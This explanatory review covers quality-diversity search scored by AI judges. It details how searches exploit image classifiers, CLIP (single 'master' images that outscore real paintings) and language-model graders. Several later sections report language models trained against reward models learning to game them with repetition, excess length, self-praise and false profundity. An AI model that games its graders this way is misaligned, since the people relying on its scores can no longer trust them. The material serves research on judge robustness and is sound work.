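In 2015 the same three researchers presented similar archives as a first version of an "Innovation Engine", meant to combine an evolutionary algorithm that collects variety with a neural network that recognises what is new and good. Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* calls the algorithm the "artist" and the network the "judge", and reports that the work won a best-paper award. Lehman, Risi and Clune's *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* describes an archive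 with cells for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, pictures encoded as CPPNs, and a classifier's confidence as the score. Almost exactly the same procedure had produced the fooling images, but this paper describes the results as pictures that people could recognise.

Some evidence supports this more favourable reading. Vice describes a skull and a butterfly as immediately recognisable. Even the fooling-image paper includes a bagel, a strawberry, a digital clock and a chain-link fence that resemble the real things once one knows the class. Nguyen and colleagues also entered a selection of their pictures in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The jury, which accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%, accepted the pictures and gave them an award, and the university's art museum displayed them.

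The right reading depends on what the judge was meant to measure. An orange-and-blue pattern in the starfish cell is a failure if quality means likeness to the named object, but it may be a success if the aim is an interesting picture, in which case the jury's opinion is relevant. However, the jury judged a selection that the researchers had made from the archive, so its award is good evidence that the archive held pictures worth exhibiting but weak evidence that AlexNet's confidence could identify them. The exhibition also supports a modest form of the hopeful view of diversity, because people could pick good pictures out of a collection that contained many bad ones.

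The award and the galleries don't show how many of the 1,000 elites a person could have named without help, and the published pictures are only a selection. It is also unclear how often an exploit kept a recognisable picture out of its cell. Picbreeder showed that CPPNs can draw some recognisable things, but perhaps the search could not have found one that drew a convincing Japanese spaniel.

### Asking people about the winners

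Lehman and colleagues extended the Innovation Engine to solid objects, and asked people whether the objects resembled the classes they were scored on. A CPPN defined each object's shape and colours. A graphics program drew the object from six angles, and GoogLeNet, a newer classifier than AlexNet, scored each view. The score in a cell was the product of the six confidences, so an object that the classifier recognised from only some angles scored low. With confidences of 0.95 from five angles and 0.1 from the sixth, the average is 0.81 but the product is 0.08.

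The survey covered 20 classes drawn from the cells where the search had reached high confidence. In each question, 23 people ranked three images by their resemblance to the named class. One image showed an evolved object with a confidence above 0.95 for that class, and another showed one with a confidence near 0.2. The third was a distractor, an object that GoogLeNet confidently assigned to a different class. People ranked both of the other images significantly above the distractor, and they did not collectively prefer the distractor in any of the 20 questions.

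The scores therefore had some connection with what people see, but the test was easy. Participants knew the class and chose among three images, so a few suitable colours could have been enough to beat an object meant to resemble something else. The original fooling images might well have passed such a test, since people could often see the connection once they knew the label. The reported significance test compares each of the two images with the distractor, so it does not show that raising the confidence from 0.2 to 0.95 made the objects look any better. That comparison matters most for an archive, because the replacement rule always keeps the higher-scoring object.

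The researchers let the background colour evolve along with the object, because a classifier may recognise a fish only against blue. This significantly raised the classifier's average confidence, but it was close to a deliberate exploit because the background is not part of the object. Letting the lighting evolve had no significant effect.

Lehman and colleagues also had five of the objects 3D-printed and gave photographs of them to the same classifier. It ranked the intended class first only for the starfish. Its first guess was a bolete (a kind of wild mushroom) for the mushroom, a hammer for the hammerhead shark, and a conch for the jellyfish, with jellyfish in fifth place. Its guesses for the goldfinch included two other colourful birds. Lehman and colleagues conclude that key features survive printing, but four of the five objects lost first place outside the conditions in which the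 search had selected them.

### What better classifiers changed

GoogLeNet's top prediction was wrong for 31.3% of photographs, compared with 42.6% for the version of AlexNet in the fooling experiment. Several of the earlier patterns still appeared. Lehman and colleagues report that the search put several copies of the same banana or matchstick into one object because repetition helped maximise confidence, as it had with flat pictures.

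Dog breeds remained difficult too. To help the search, the researchers added cells for broader categories, such as dogs, and scored each one by adding the confidences of all the classes within it. A picture that gets 10% for each of ten breeds then scores 100% as a dog, and its offspring may specialise in one breed. The extra cells raised the average confidence in short runs, which fits the idea that the classifier splits its confidence among breeds. In the long runs, many single-breed cells still stalled.

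The better of the two long runs took about three weeks on a gaming laptop to complete 2.5 million evaluations. By the end, 18.2% of its cells had an average confidence above 0.85 across the six views. The gap between this figure and AlexNet's median of 88.11% does not show that GoogLeNet was harder to fool, because a solid object has to score well across six views, while a flat picture needs only one. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved flat pictures against GoogLeNet, and AlexNet gave about a fifth of them the same label.

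GoogLeNet is more than a decade old, so these figures are not estimates for a current classifier. But greater accuracy on photographs doesn't remove the cause that Nguyen and colleagues propose. Even a more accurate classifier cannot indicate that a picture shows none of its classes if it must distribute all of its confidence over a fixed list of them. A search may take longer to find a meaningless pattern that such a classifier labels a starfish, but the replacement rule would still keep the pattern.

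## What fills the cells when CLIP is the judge?

Unlike an image classifier, CLIP can score a picture against any caption, so a user can ask for an archive of portraits of a named singer, or of hikers. In the classifier archive, a picture's 1,000 confidences had to add up to 1. CLIP scores have no such limit, so one picture can score high for many captions at once, and researchers have made pictures that do. In archives of generated faces, searches have also filled cells with pictures unlike those the image generator was trained to produce.

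### The CLIP score

CLIP consists of two networks called encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. CLIP's developers trained them together so that a picture and its own caption would get similar lists. If we treat the lists as vectors and write $g(x)$ for the vector of picture $x$ and $f(c)$ for the vector of caption $c$, the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

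$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(c) \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each vector had only two numbers, a picture at (3, 4) and a caption at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling either vector doesn't change the score, because it depends only on direction.

In practice, even a picture that fits its caption well scores only about 0.3, far below 1. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues scored ten famous paintings against their titles and artists in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023). Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for its own title and at most 0.20 for any other, so CLIP matched all ten correctly.

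### One image for ten paintings

The researchers then looked for a single image that would score highly for all ten titles, which they call a CLIPMasterPrint. The search maximises the lowest of the ten scores:

$$\max_x \; \min_{k=1,\dots,10} \; s(x, c_k)$$

If the search had maximised the average instead, an excellent match for the *Mona Lisa* could have offset a poor match for *Guernica*.

They made one image by gradient ascent, starting from random pixels. Each of the 1,000 steps raised the image's score for whichever title scored lowest. They made another in the same way from an ordinary picture, but let each colour value move by at most 15 on its scale of 0 to 255. This second image still resembles a natural picture, with some odd patterns on top. Both methods require access to CLIP's weights.

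The last image came from CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs only the scores. It samples candidates around a search point, moves the point towards the best ones, and adapts its sampling to the directions that worked. Here it altered the input codes of an image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image system, for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each.

| Title | The painting itself | Best of the other nine paintings | Gradient ascent from noise | Gradient ascent from a picture | CMA-ES |
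|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mona Lisa* | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| *The Starry Night* | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| *The Kiss* | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| *Las Meninas* | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The image made from noise scored 0.54 or 0.55 for every title. The CMA-ES image scored lowest of the three, but it outscored nine of the paintings and tied with *Las Meninas* to two decimal places. People cannot recognise anything in either image.

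The scores reported by Freiberger and colleagues show what could happen in an archive, although they did not use one. Suppose an archive had ten cells, one per title, and a picture's score in each cell was its CLIP score for that title. The ten correct paintings would fill the archive and give a QD-score of 2.90. The single image made from noise would take all ten cells, the most extreme form of a shared exploit, and raise the QD-score to 5.43 without changing coverage. Applying softmax to the ten CLIP scores would stop one image from scoring highly in all ten cells, but the judge would then reward features that merely distinguish one title from the other nine, as AlexNet did.

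The effect also held for far more captions. The researchers made images that each targeted 25 ImageNet classes at once, then compared their scores with those of real validation photographs of those classes. The image made from noise outscored 99.92% of the photographs, and the CMA-ES image outscored 97.92%. For the 975 classes not used in the search, the two images still outscored 87% and 74% of the photographs, respectively.

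Freiberger and colleagues suspected that the images would also score well for captions with related meanings. To test this, they took words for kinds of dog, vegetable, motor vehicle and musical instrument, and made images for half of the words in each group. With a few exceptions, the images scored only slightly lower for the other half. An exploit for some breeds of dog can therefore work for breeds that the search didn't include.

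### Why a real painting can lose

Simple geometry shows why low scores for real matches are a weakness. If ten captions had vectors at right angles to one another, an image vector equally close to all ten would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.32$ with each. A real painting gets about the same score for its own title, so a compromise between ten unrelated captions could compete with the right image for each of them.

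A score of 0.54 for all ten requires the caption vectors to have something in common. If $u$ is the image's vector and $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ are the captions' vectors, all scaled to length 1, then

$$\sum_k u \cdot t_k \le \Big\lVert \sum_k t_k \Big\rVert = \sqrt{10 + 90\,\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average cosine between two different captions. The ten scores add up to 5.43, so $\bar\rho$ must be at least 0.22. An image can therefore gain on all ten titles by moving in the direction they share.

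Freiberger and colleagues propose that the modality gap keeps ordinary pictures from moving far in that direction. CLIP puts picture vectors and caption vectors in separate regions, which limits how close a natural picture can get to its caption. An unnatural picture is not bound by this limit, so its vector may lie closer to many captions than any photograph's does.

Two of their results fit this explanation. Limiting the change to each colour value to 10 or less worked poorly, which suggests that the image has to move well away from natural pictures. The altered picture that still looked natural seems similar to the original to a person, but CLIP's image encoder places the two far apart, with a cosine of only 0.29.

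The strongest evidence comes from a defence in which the researchers moved all picture vectors a quarter of the way towards the captions' average position, and all caption vectors a quarter of the way towards the pictures'. This halved the distance between the two averages. They chose the size of the shift to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. Before the shift, the existing master images for 25 classes outscored nearly all of the photographs. After it, they outscored about 3% or fewer.

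The researchers then ran the searches again on the altered model. The new images outscored 63% of the photographs when made from noise, 45% when made from a picture, and 39% when made by CMA-ES. Narrowing the gap made CLIP harder to exploit. But a single image that beats 39% of real photographs across 25 classes would still be a serious problem in an archive, where the search continues after any repair.

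Another defence was to train CLIP further on noise and fooling images, with a special label for pictures that show nothing. The old fooling image then scored much lower, but a new one, made for the retrained model, scored about as well as the average real photograph.

The researchers also trained a separate network to detect the images made from ordinary pictures. It was right 99% of the time on a test set in which half the images were of this kind. The test images came from the same procedure as the training images, so this result doesn't show how well the detector would work against a search that also selected for images that evade it. A search would do this if its archive used the detector to reject pictures.

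BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models that also compare pictures with text, were vulnerable too. A version of CLIP with a different type of image encoder was somewhat less vulnerable, and the fooling images only matched the scores of the real photographs. BLIP and SigLIP date from 2022 and 2023, and these results may not carry over to a judge that writes out a grade for a picture. Such a judge's score is not an angle between two vectors, so its weaknesses could be quite different.

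### Latent space illumination

Most archives with CLIP as the judge use a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The search changes the code instead of the raw pixels. Filling an archive this way is called latent space illumination, and researchers first used it to make video game levels.

*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) introduced a version that used CLIP with StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces. CLIP scored each face by how well it matched the prompt "Elon Musk with short hair." How well the face matched "A person with red hair." and "A man with blue eyes." determined its place in an archive of 40,000 cells.

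In that study, MAP-Elites filled 23% of the cells. The best algorithm filled 31% and used the gradients of CLIP and StyleGAN, which show how to change a code to raise its score or move it to another cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis described this algorithm's results as "a diverse range of high-quality images".

Two years later, the same researchers were much more critical of the benchmark. In *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023) ran it with the prompt "A photo of Beyonce." and found that doing well on it could conflict with producing good pictures. All of the algorithms that didn't use gradients eventually left StyleGAN's training distribution, the range of codes from which StyleGAN had learned to draw faces, and the resulting archives contained poor images.

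They give two reasons. First, a code outside the training distribution can produce a picture that CLIP scores highly even though it doesn't match the prompt. Second, the descriptors are also CLIP scores, so filling the archive requires faces with low scores as well as high ones. The easiest way to get a low score for "A small child." may be to produce a picture that doesn't look like a person.

A search can also drift outside the generator's training distribution even when nothing rewards it for doing so. Suppose a generator learned from codes made of 512 independent standard normal numbers. Nearly all such codes lie between 20 and 25 units from the origin. If every mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each number, 25 successive mutations double the variance, and a typical code then lies 32 units out, where the generator had practically no training. Selection can prevent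 this drift only if CLIP gives the resulting pictures lower scores and there are higher-scoring ones to replace them.

### How one algorithm stayed inside for longer

CMA-MAE, the new algorithm in the 2023 study, stayed inside the training distribution longer than the others. It builds on CMA-ME, an earlier method that combines CMA-ES with an archive. Both CMA-ME and CMA-MAE move the search towards candidates that improve the archive most, but they measure improvement differently.

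CMA-ME compares a candidate's score with that of the cell's elite. If a search finds five faces in a row that each score 100 in the same cell, which was empty at first, the improvements are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The search therefore leaves at once for other cells. CMA-MAE compares the candidate with a threshold $t$ for the cell, which rises gradually whenever a candidate with score $s$ beats it:

$$t \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,t + \alpha s$$

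With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold that starts at zero, the same five faces count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search stays longer in a region with good scores before it explores. Fontaine and Nikolaidis credit this for the slower drift. In the Beyoncé runs, they set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and started each threshold at 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. The starting value may have helped too, because it made the search less likely to explore regions where faces scored below 55.

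CMA-MAE also had the highest QD-score in the Beyoncé runs, 17.67, compared with 12.85 for MAP-Elites. These scores are averaged over all cells, including empty ones, so dividing by coverage gives the average for the elites alone, about 70 for CMA-MAE and 66 for MAP-Elites. Most of CMA-MAE's lead came from filling more cells, 25% compared with 19% for MAP-Elites. All of these numbers depend on CLIP's judgments, so they don't show how many of the faces looked like Beyoncé, or like faces at all.

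### Restarts and a better set-up

To limit the drift, Fontaine and Nikolaidis added a timeout. After 50 iterations, the algorithm drops its current search point and restarts from a randomly chosen elite, so each search has less time to leave the distribution. But the elites come from the archive, so if drifted pictures already fill some of its cells, a restart can begin outside the distribution.

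Frequent restarts also leave an algorithm little chance to benefit from a better way of exploring. In the benchmark with gradients, the new threshold rule gave no significant advantage over the older method, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute this to the restart rules that kept both searches inside the distribution.

They then built an improved set-up using ideas from people who make art with CLIP. The new prompt was "A photo of the face of Tom Cruise.", with age and hair length as descriptors. They made several changes at once:

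- StyleGAN2, which draws better pictures, replaced StyleGAN. The search could alter 9,216 numbers instead of 512, which gave finer control over the face.
- CLIP scored 32 random cutouts of each picture, and the algorithm used the average. This makes the scores and gradients less erratic.
- Each descriptor used a pair of opposite prompts. For age, the algorithm subtracted the match with Tom Cruise as an elderly person from the match with him as a small child.
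- The search began from the best-scored of 512 random codes.
- A penalty lowered the score of codes outside the training distribution.

The cutouts may also help against images like those of Freiberger and colleagues. When they blurred any one square of a master image, its score fell by 0.1 to 0.2, much more than a real painting's did, and they describe such images as vulnerable to cropping. But they made these images without cutouts, and a search scored on cutouts could favour patterns that survive cropping.

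The paired prompts deal with part of the descriptor problem. An unrecognisable picture matches neither a child nor an elderly person, so the difference between its two scores is near zero and it is placed towards the middle of the age scale. With a single prompt, its low score would have placed it at one end, where it could fill cells that are hard to reach with a real face.

To build the penalty, Fontaine and Nikolaidis drew 10,000 random inputs, passed them through the part of StyleGAN2 that produces its internal codes, and recorded the average and spread of each number. A code's distance from the average, taking the spread into account, shows how unusual it is. In outline, the score of a code $w$ becomes

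$$s'(w) = s(w) - P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is zero inside a ball around the average and grows with distance outside it. With this in place, the gradient-based algorithms no longer needed the special restart rules. The version with the gradual threshold, CMA-MAEGA, now did significantly better than its predecessor, CMA-MEGA.

| Algorithm | Uses gradients | Coverage | QD-score | Average score of an elite |
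|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | No | 4.48% | −936.96 | about −20,900 |
| MAP-Elites (line) | No | 8.81% | −236.65 | about −2,700 |
| CMA-MEGA | Yes | 14.91% | 9.17 | about 62 |
| CMA-MAEGA | Yes | 18.62% | 11.51 | about 62 |

The last column is the QD-score divided by coverage. "Line" is a version of MAP-Elites that also mixes pairs of elites. Both versions of MAP-Elites drifted out of the distribution despite the penalty. Even an item with a score of −20,000 can enter an empty cell and become a parent, so the penalty made the drift visible in the QD-score but did not prevent it. The other two algorithms follow gradients of the penalised score, which point back towards the distribution when a code leaves it.

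Because all the changes were made at once, the experiment can't show how much the penalty contributed to the better pictures. The main results are also still reported as QD-score and coverage, with a sample of the archive's faces.

### The penalty in a newer benchmark

The penalty is now part of a harder version of the benchmark. In *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) used StyleGAN3 to search for images matching the prompt "A photo of the face of a hiker". The archive had one cell for each of 10,000 landscape photographs, and CLIP also chose the landscape that best suited each face. The score combined the match with the prompt, the match with the chosen landscape, and the penalty.

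The line version of MAP-Elites filled 7.49% of the cells, the highest coverage of the four algorithms tested, but its QD-score was −51,827, an average of about −69 per elite on a scale with a maximum of 1. The new algorithm, Discount Model Search, filled only 3.77% but had a QD-score of 215, or about 0.57 per elite. A comparison of coverage alone would have favored the archive full of drifted codes. Even the difference in QD-score was not statistically significant, because the results of MAP-Elites varied so much between runs.

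Discount Model Search replaces CMA-MAE's separate thresholds with a neural network that estimates the threshold for any set of descriptors. This gives the search a second learned model to exploit. In a test problem where every item had the same score, the algorithm reached a QD-score of 2,064 under its usual restart rule and 7,982 when it restarted every 100 iterations. Tjanaka and colleagues speculate that the search had been "hacking" the network by moving to nearby descriptors where the estimated threshold was still low, which earned it credit for improvement without much exploration. Restarts would interrupt this, but the researchers did not test the explanation directly.

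### What a distance penalty cannot catch

The penalty measures how unusual a code is, which need not depend on whether the picture fits the prompt. Tjanaka and colleagues show a baby bundled up for the snow among the hikers from their archive. The baby suits the snowy landscape and the picture could well be realistic, so its code may incur no penalty. Only CLIP's score can then exclude the picture for not showing a hiker.

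Cells can also share errors of this kind. Suppose CLIP overrates any face in a woolly hat as a hiker. StyleGAN3 can generate woolly hats without leaving its training distribution, so the hat could raise the score in hundreds of landscape cells. Even without such a feature, the optimiser's curse favours realistic faces that CLIP overrates.

The distance is only a rough guide to what the generator can draw well. The benchmark's penalty uses the average and spread of each number in a code, so a code could have ordinary values throughout and still combine them in a way that never occurred in training. The ball can contain such codes, and the generator may draw them badly. A smaller ball would exclude more of them, but also more of the unusual faces a user might want.

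The method also needs a generator with a known range of normal inputs. An archive of raw pixels, or of the small pattern-drawing networks that fooled AlexNet, has no training distribution from which to measure a distance. A generator without a penalty is not enough, since Freiberger and colleagues' CMA-ES image was unrecognisable even though it came from Stable Diffusion's decoder.

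## What fills the cells when a language model grades the text?

CLIP can only measure how closely a picture matches a caption, but a language model can answer questions about a text, such as whether a story has an interesting plot. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley and colleagues used such answers to fill archives with opinions about vegetables and short stories about a spy and a politician. Some cells held readable prose, but others held one sentence repeated three times or a story that opened with praise for itself. The judge scored these texts near the maximum too.

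### How a "yes" becomes a score

The judge was a language model with 70 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to follow instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score that they computed from its answer to a yes-or-no question amounts to

$$s(x) = \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid x)}{p(\text{yes} \mid x) + p(\text{no} \mid x)}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.02, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60/0.62 = 0.97.

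A score near 1 therefore means that the judge is almost certain the answer is "yes". At 0.95, "yes" is 19 times as likely as "no", and at 0.995 it is 199 times as likely. But the judge can be certain that a dull story passes, because a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how good the story is.

The researchers asked different questions about stories and opinions. For stories, they asked whether the text was a high-quality short story about the two characters. They listed good flow and an interesting plot as merits, and repeated sentences, titles and URLs as faults. For opinions, they asked only whether the text was about someone's liking or dislike of vegetables, with an explanation, so even a badly written opinion can deserve a firm "yes".

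Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, counts both omitted requirements and wrongly assessed ones as errors in a score. An omitted requirement may be enough to explain why a clumsy opinion gets 0.99, but if a story gets 0.99 despite faults named in the question, the judge has assessed it wrongly.

### Elites as examples

The texts were written by a smaller model with 13 billion parameters. It was a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Its prompt contained three examples from the archive's elites, each under a heading such as "Here is a random opinion piece", and the model continued with a fourth.

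The judge then scored the new text and placed it in one of 20 cells. For opinions, the cells ranged from negative to positive. For stories, they ranged from horror to romance in one set of archives and from tragic to happy endings in another. Each run repeated this cycle 2,000 times.

If all three examples are repetitive, the obvious continuation is a fourth repetitive text. Bradley and colleagues also tried a slower version, which stored the three examples used to generate each elite and replaced only one at a time.

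### Texts from several cells

In one opinion archive, the published elites from late in the run each consist of one sentence written three times with small changes, such as "and" in place of "but".

| Cell (0 = most negative, 19 = most positive) | What the repeated sentence claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The writer dislikes vegetables and prefers meat, fish, cheese and milk products | 0.99 |
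| 5 | People need vegetables for vitamin A, but they taste awful | 0.99 |
| 10 | Vegetables are good for health but not very tasty | 0.99 |
| 15 | Vegetables supply vitamin K but taste bland | 0.99 |
| 19 | Vegetables supply vitamins A and K but are a little boring | 0.99 |

In a second archive, which had narrower cells at the ends of the scale, the elite of cell 10 also scored 0.99. It began with the claim that the writer both likes and doesn't like vegetables.

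The repetition looks like a shared exploit, since it appears all along the scale, and three sentences about vegetables may raise the judge's confidence in the topic more than one would. The repetition could also come from the writer, which was given repetitive examples to continue. Nguyen and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in pictures by deleting the extra copies and rescoring the result, and the same test would work here.

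The story archives repeated plots. In one archive, the elites of cells 0, 5, 10 and 15 are all about a spy who steals jewels from a wealthy politician's home and returns days later for money from the safe. The version nearest horror adds that intruders will be shot, and the next adds barbed wire. All four scored 0.98 or 0.99. Any one of them might pass as a simple story, but together they would disappoint a reader who wanted four different ones.

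Three other story elites each scored 0.99 despite faults that the question should have caught. One is only two sentences, in which a politician and a spy each want to discover what the other is hiding. Another opens like a blurb, with "Suspenseful and exciting, this story was about a spy". The third ends with the title and author of a John le Carré novel, although the question lists titles as a fault. Without rescoring, it is unclear whether the blurb-like opening or the title raised the score, but neither kept the story out of its cell.

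In the poetry archive, Bradley and colleagues noticed that the poems GPT-4 marked higher tended to be longer, except for haiku. They also fitted their genres better in some ways, for example with more consistent rhymes in a sonnet. But one reflective limerick marked 9 has five stanzas, while another marked 7 has the usual five lines. A bias toward length can raise the mark of a poem that breaks the limerick form.

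### The human study

To compare the scores with human opinion, the researchers chose 28 sets of five texts. Two of six annotators rated each text from 1 to 5, considering flow, plot, repetition and relevance, and assigned it to a category such as positive, negative or neutral. This produced 280 annotations.

The annotators were co-authors of the paper and some of their colleagues. They rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them. The two ratings of a text differed by 0.9 points on average, and by two or three points in a fifth of cases.

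The results include a human QD-score, which depends on both ratings and categories. The researchers took the mean rating for each category that an annotator found in the set, added the means, and divided by 15, the highest possible total for three categories. Suppose an annotator rates two positive texts 4 and 2, a neutral one 3, and two negative ones 5 each. The means are 3, 3 and 5, so the score is 11/15 = 0.73. Without the neutral text, it would be 8/15 = 0.53.

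Five texts are a small sample of an archive with 20 cells. Each set also came from only one of five runs, the one with the median QD-score, so the ratings don't measure how much text quality varied between runs.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked people to choose between passages by human writers and by language models imitating well-known authors. When the models worked from a prompt, 28 expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases, while 131 lay judges preferred the models' writing. Ratings from a few colleagues could therefore differ from those of either group, and are better evidence of gross faults, such as a repeated sentence, than of fine differences in style.

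### Where ratings stop following the score

Over most of the scale, people gave higher ratings to texts with higher scores from the language model. The correlation disappeared between 0.995 and 1, where Bradley and colleagues suspected reward hacking.

Two opinions from the most negative cell show how this can happen. One complains that vegetables are bland and says the writer would rather have a packet of crisps. It scored 0.977, and both raters gave it 5. The other keeps repeating the same complaint about vegetables. The raters gave it an average of only 2.5, but it scored 0.995, so the replacement rule would keep it over the first.

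However, neither text came from a search that used an archive, and the plot of ratings against scores has the same limitation because it pools texts from several search methods. Of the 24 sets whose searches did not use an embedding judge, half came from archives and half from methods that did not breed from an archive, though the researchers later sorted those methods' output into cells. The plot shows that the judge's highest scores are unreliable, but not that archives produce more texts with unreliable high scores than other searches do.

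A more innocent explanation is that all texts scoring above 0.995 may be about equally good, in which case disagreement between raters could hide any trend. But even then, the judge's scores could not be used to decide which of these texts should get a cell. An archive makes many of its late replacements near the top of the scale, where a text scoring 0.998 displaces one scoring 0.996 whether or not the difference reflects quality.

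The scores also did not reflect improvements in the model writing the stories. The average human rating rose from 3.43 with a 13-billion-parameter model to 3.60 with 30 billion parameters and 4.03 with 70 billion, but the largest model's QD-score settled below those of the other two. Coverage could explain part of this, but choosing a model by QD-score would still have ruled out the one whose stories people rated highest.

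### The embedding judge

Bradley and colleagues also tested an embedding model as the judge. Like CLIP, it scores by the cosine between two vectors, which here represent a text and a query. For opinion pieces, the query was "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods".

The highest-scoring texts came to resemble the query. This is to be expected, since few texts can be closer in meaning to a sentence than a near-copy of it. A good opinion contains reasons, examples and perhaps a joke, and each of these may move its vector away from the query. The highest possible score from such a judge may therefore go to a degenerate text.

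The human ratings compare four versions of the search under each judge:

| Start of the archive | Examples replaced at each step | Mean rating, embedding judge | Mean rating, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seeds | All three | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Human-written seeds | All three | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| No seeds | One | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Human-written seeds | One | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The language-model judge led to better ratings in every pair, with an average of 3.2 against 1.9. The first pair is weak evidence because the two raters' averages for the language-model set differed by 1.4 points, far more than the gap between the judges in that pair. Each figure is based on only five texts.

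Besides scoring quality differently, the embedding model had 13 billion parameters, against 70 billion for the other judge, and it also assigned the texts to cells. But the score was probably the main cause, because the texts resembled the query and nothing about the cells would favour a copy of it. The result should still hold for newer embedding models that score texts by closeness to a short query, because the weakness is in the scoring rule.

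### Archives with and without seeds

In the default set-up, the first prompts contained three short opinions written by people, one in favour of vegetables, one against them and one neutral. Bradley and colleagues also started archives without these seeds, using texts that the writer produced from the instruction alone.

Across the three kinds of archive, the sets from unseeded runs had an average human QD-score of 0.383, compared with 0.772 for the sets from seeded runs. The average ratings were 2.2 and 3.9, respectively. The judge's QD-scores differed much less, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers suspect that the unseeded searches drifted to unusual texts that scored well but were poor across the cells.

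Separate ratings for each kind of archive show how uneven the effect was:

| Archive | No seeds, all three examples replaced | Seeds, all three replaced | No seeds, one replaced | Seeds, one replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Stories by genre | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Stories by ending | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Seeded texts got higher ratings than unseeded ones in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the opinion archive with slow replacement, where the unseeded texts did better. Slow replacement may have stopped a bad phrase from taking over the whole prompt at once, although it did not protect the unseeded genre archive in this way.

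The texts suggest how seeds help. A base model learns from web pages, so when it continues a bare instruction it may add a title or a URL, or repeat the instruction. Early texts in the unseeded runs often contained such additions. If the judge overlooks them, the text becomes an elite, and the writer then receives it as an example to follow. In the unseeded opinion archive with full replacement, all five texts in the human study contained the phrase "Below is a random opinion piece" or "Here is a random opinion piece", copied from the kind of heading used in the prompts.

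Selection removed some of this debris. For example, URLs became rarer in several runs. The judge tolerated the debris that remained, including false titles on stories, even though the question included an instruction to reject such titles.

When the search starts from seeds, the writer's first prompt contains three pieces of ordinary prose. The writer continues in the same style, so the first elites are ordinary prose too, and later prompts contain those elites. This makes the search less likely to find the strange texts that the judge overrates. Seeds do for text some of what StyleGAN's training distribution does for faces, but no penalty keeps the search near them. As elites replace the seeds in the prompt, the seeds affect the search only through the texts descended from them.

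In a seeded opinion archive, one elite repeated the phrase "I would rather eat scrambled eggs", and another repeated "At a restaurant". A control method that kept the seeds in every prompt and never bred from its own output had the highest average rating, 4.1, in the study's main comparison.

### Newer judges and old tricks

These models date from 2023. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly train a writer against a judge or test judges on fixed texts, and do not use archives, but they still show which kinds of text a newer judge overrates.

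Plain repetition still fools small models. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model against a 3-billion-parameter judge. The model learned to write overlong replies, repeat recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. The last trick resembles the single picture that matched ten titles. Filters and a length-based reward dealt with some of the simpler tricks, but others then appeared.

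All of these tricks worked less well on Claude-4.5-Opus, a far more capable model. A judge that capable would probably also mark down a sentence about vitamin K written three times. The researchers found that tricks learned on a small judge transfer poorly to a stronger one. But they did not train against Claude, because of its cost and rate limits, so they did not test whether a search aimed at the stronger judge would fail.

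Length and self-praise have persisted longer as ways to exploit the judge. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compares versions of a model with 32 billion parameters. The version trained against a reward model that gives each text a single score wrote responses about 50% longer than the version trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example texts. The explanations and praise it added to its own writing were more than three times as long. The story that opened with a description of itself as suspenseful and exciting is another example of this self-praise.

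*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists, in chronological order, the faults found during training for creative writing and the penalty for each. At step 10, the fault was dialogue that sounds profound but is circular or contradictory. At step 25, it was stories of well over 2,000 words with extra scenes and epilogues, which scored higher than more focused ones. By step 50, stories were adding sentimental paragraphs after their natural end. The list was still growing at step 85, so the model evidently had more than one way to get a high score from its judge.

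Large commercial models also overrate false profundity. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich asked models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate sentences for literary quality. He began with a sentence about a man walking down a street in the rain, then added bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The models gave high ratings to passages that were almost complete nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. The work has not yet passed peer review, and the news report gives no average ratings. If the effect is real, a few such phrases could raise the score of a story in almost any genre.

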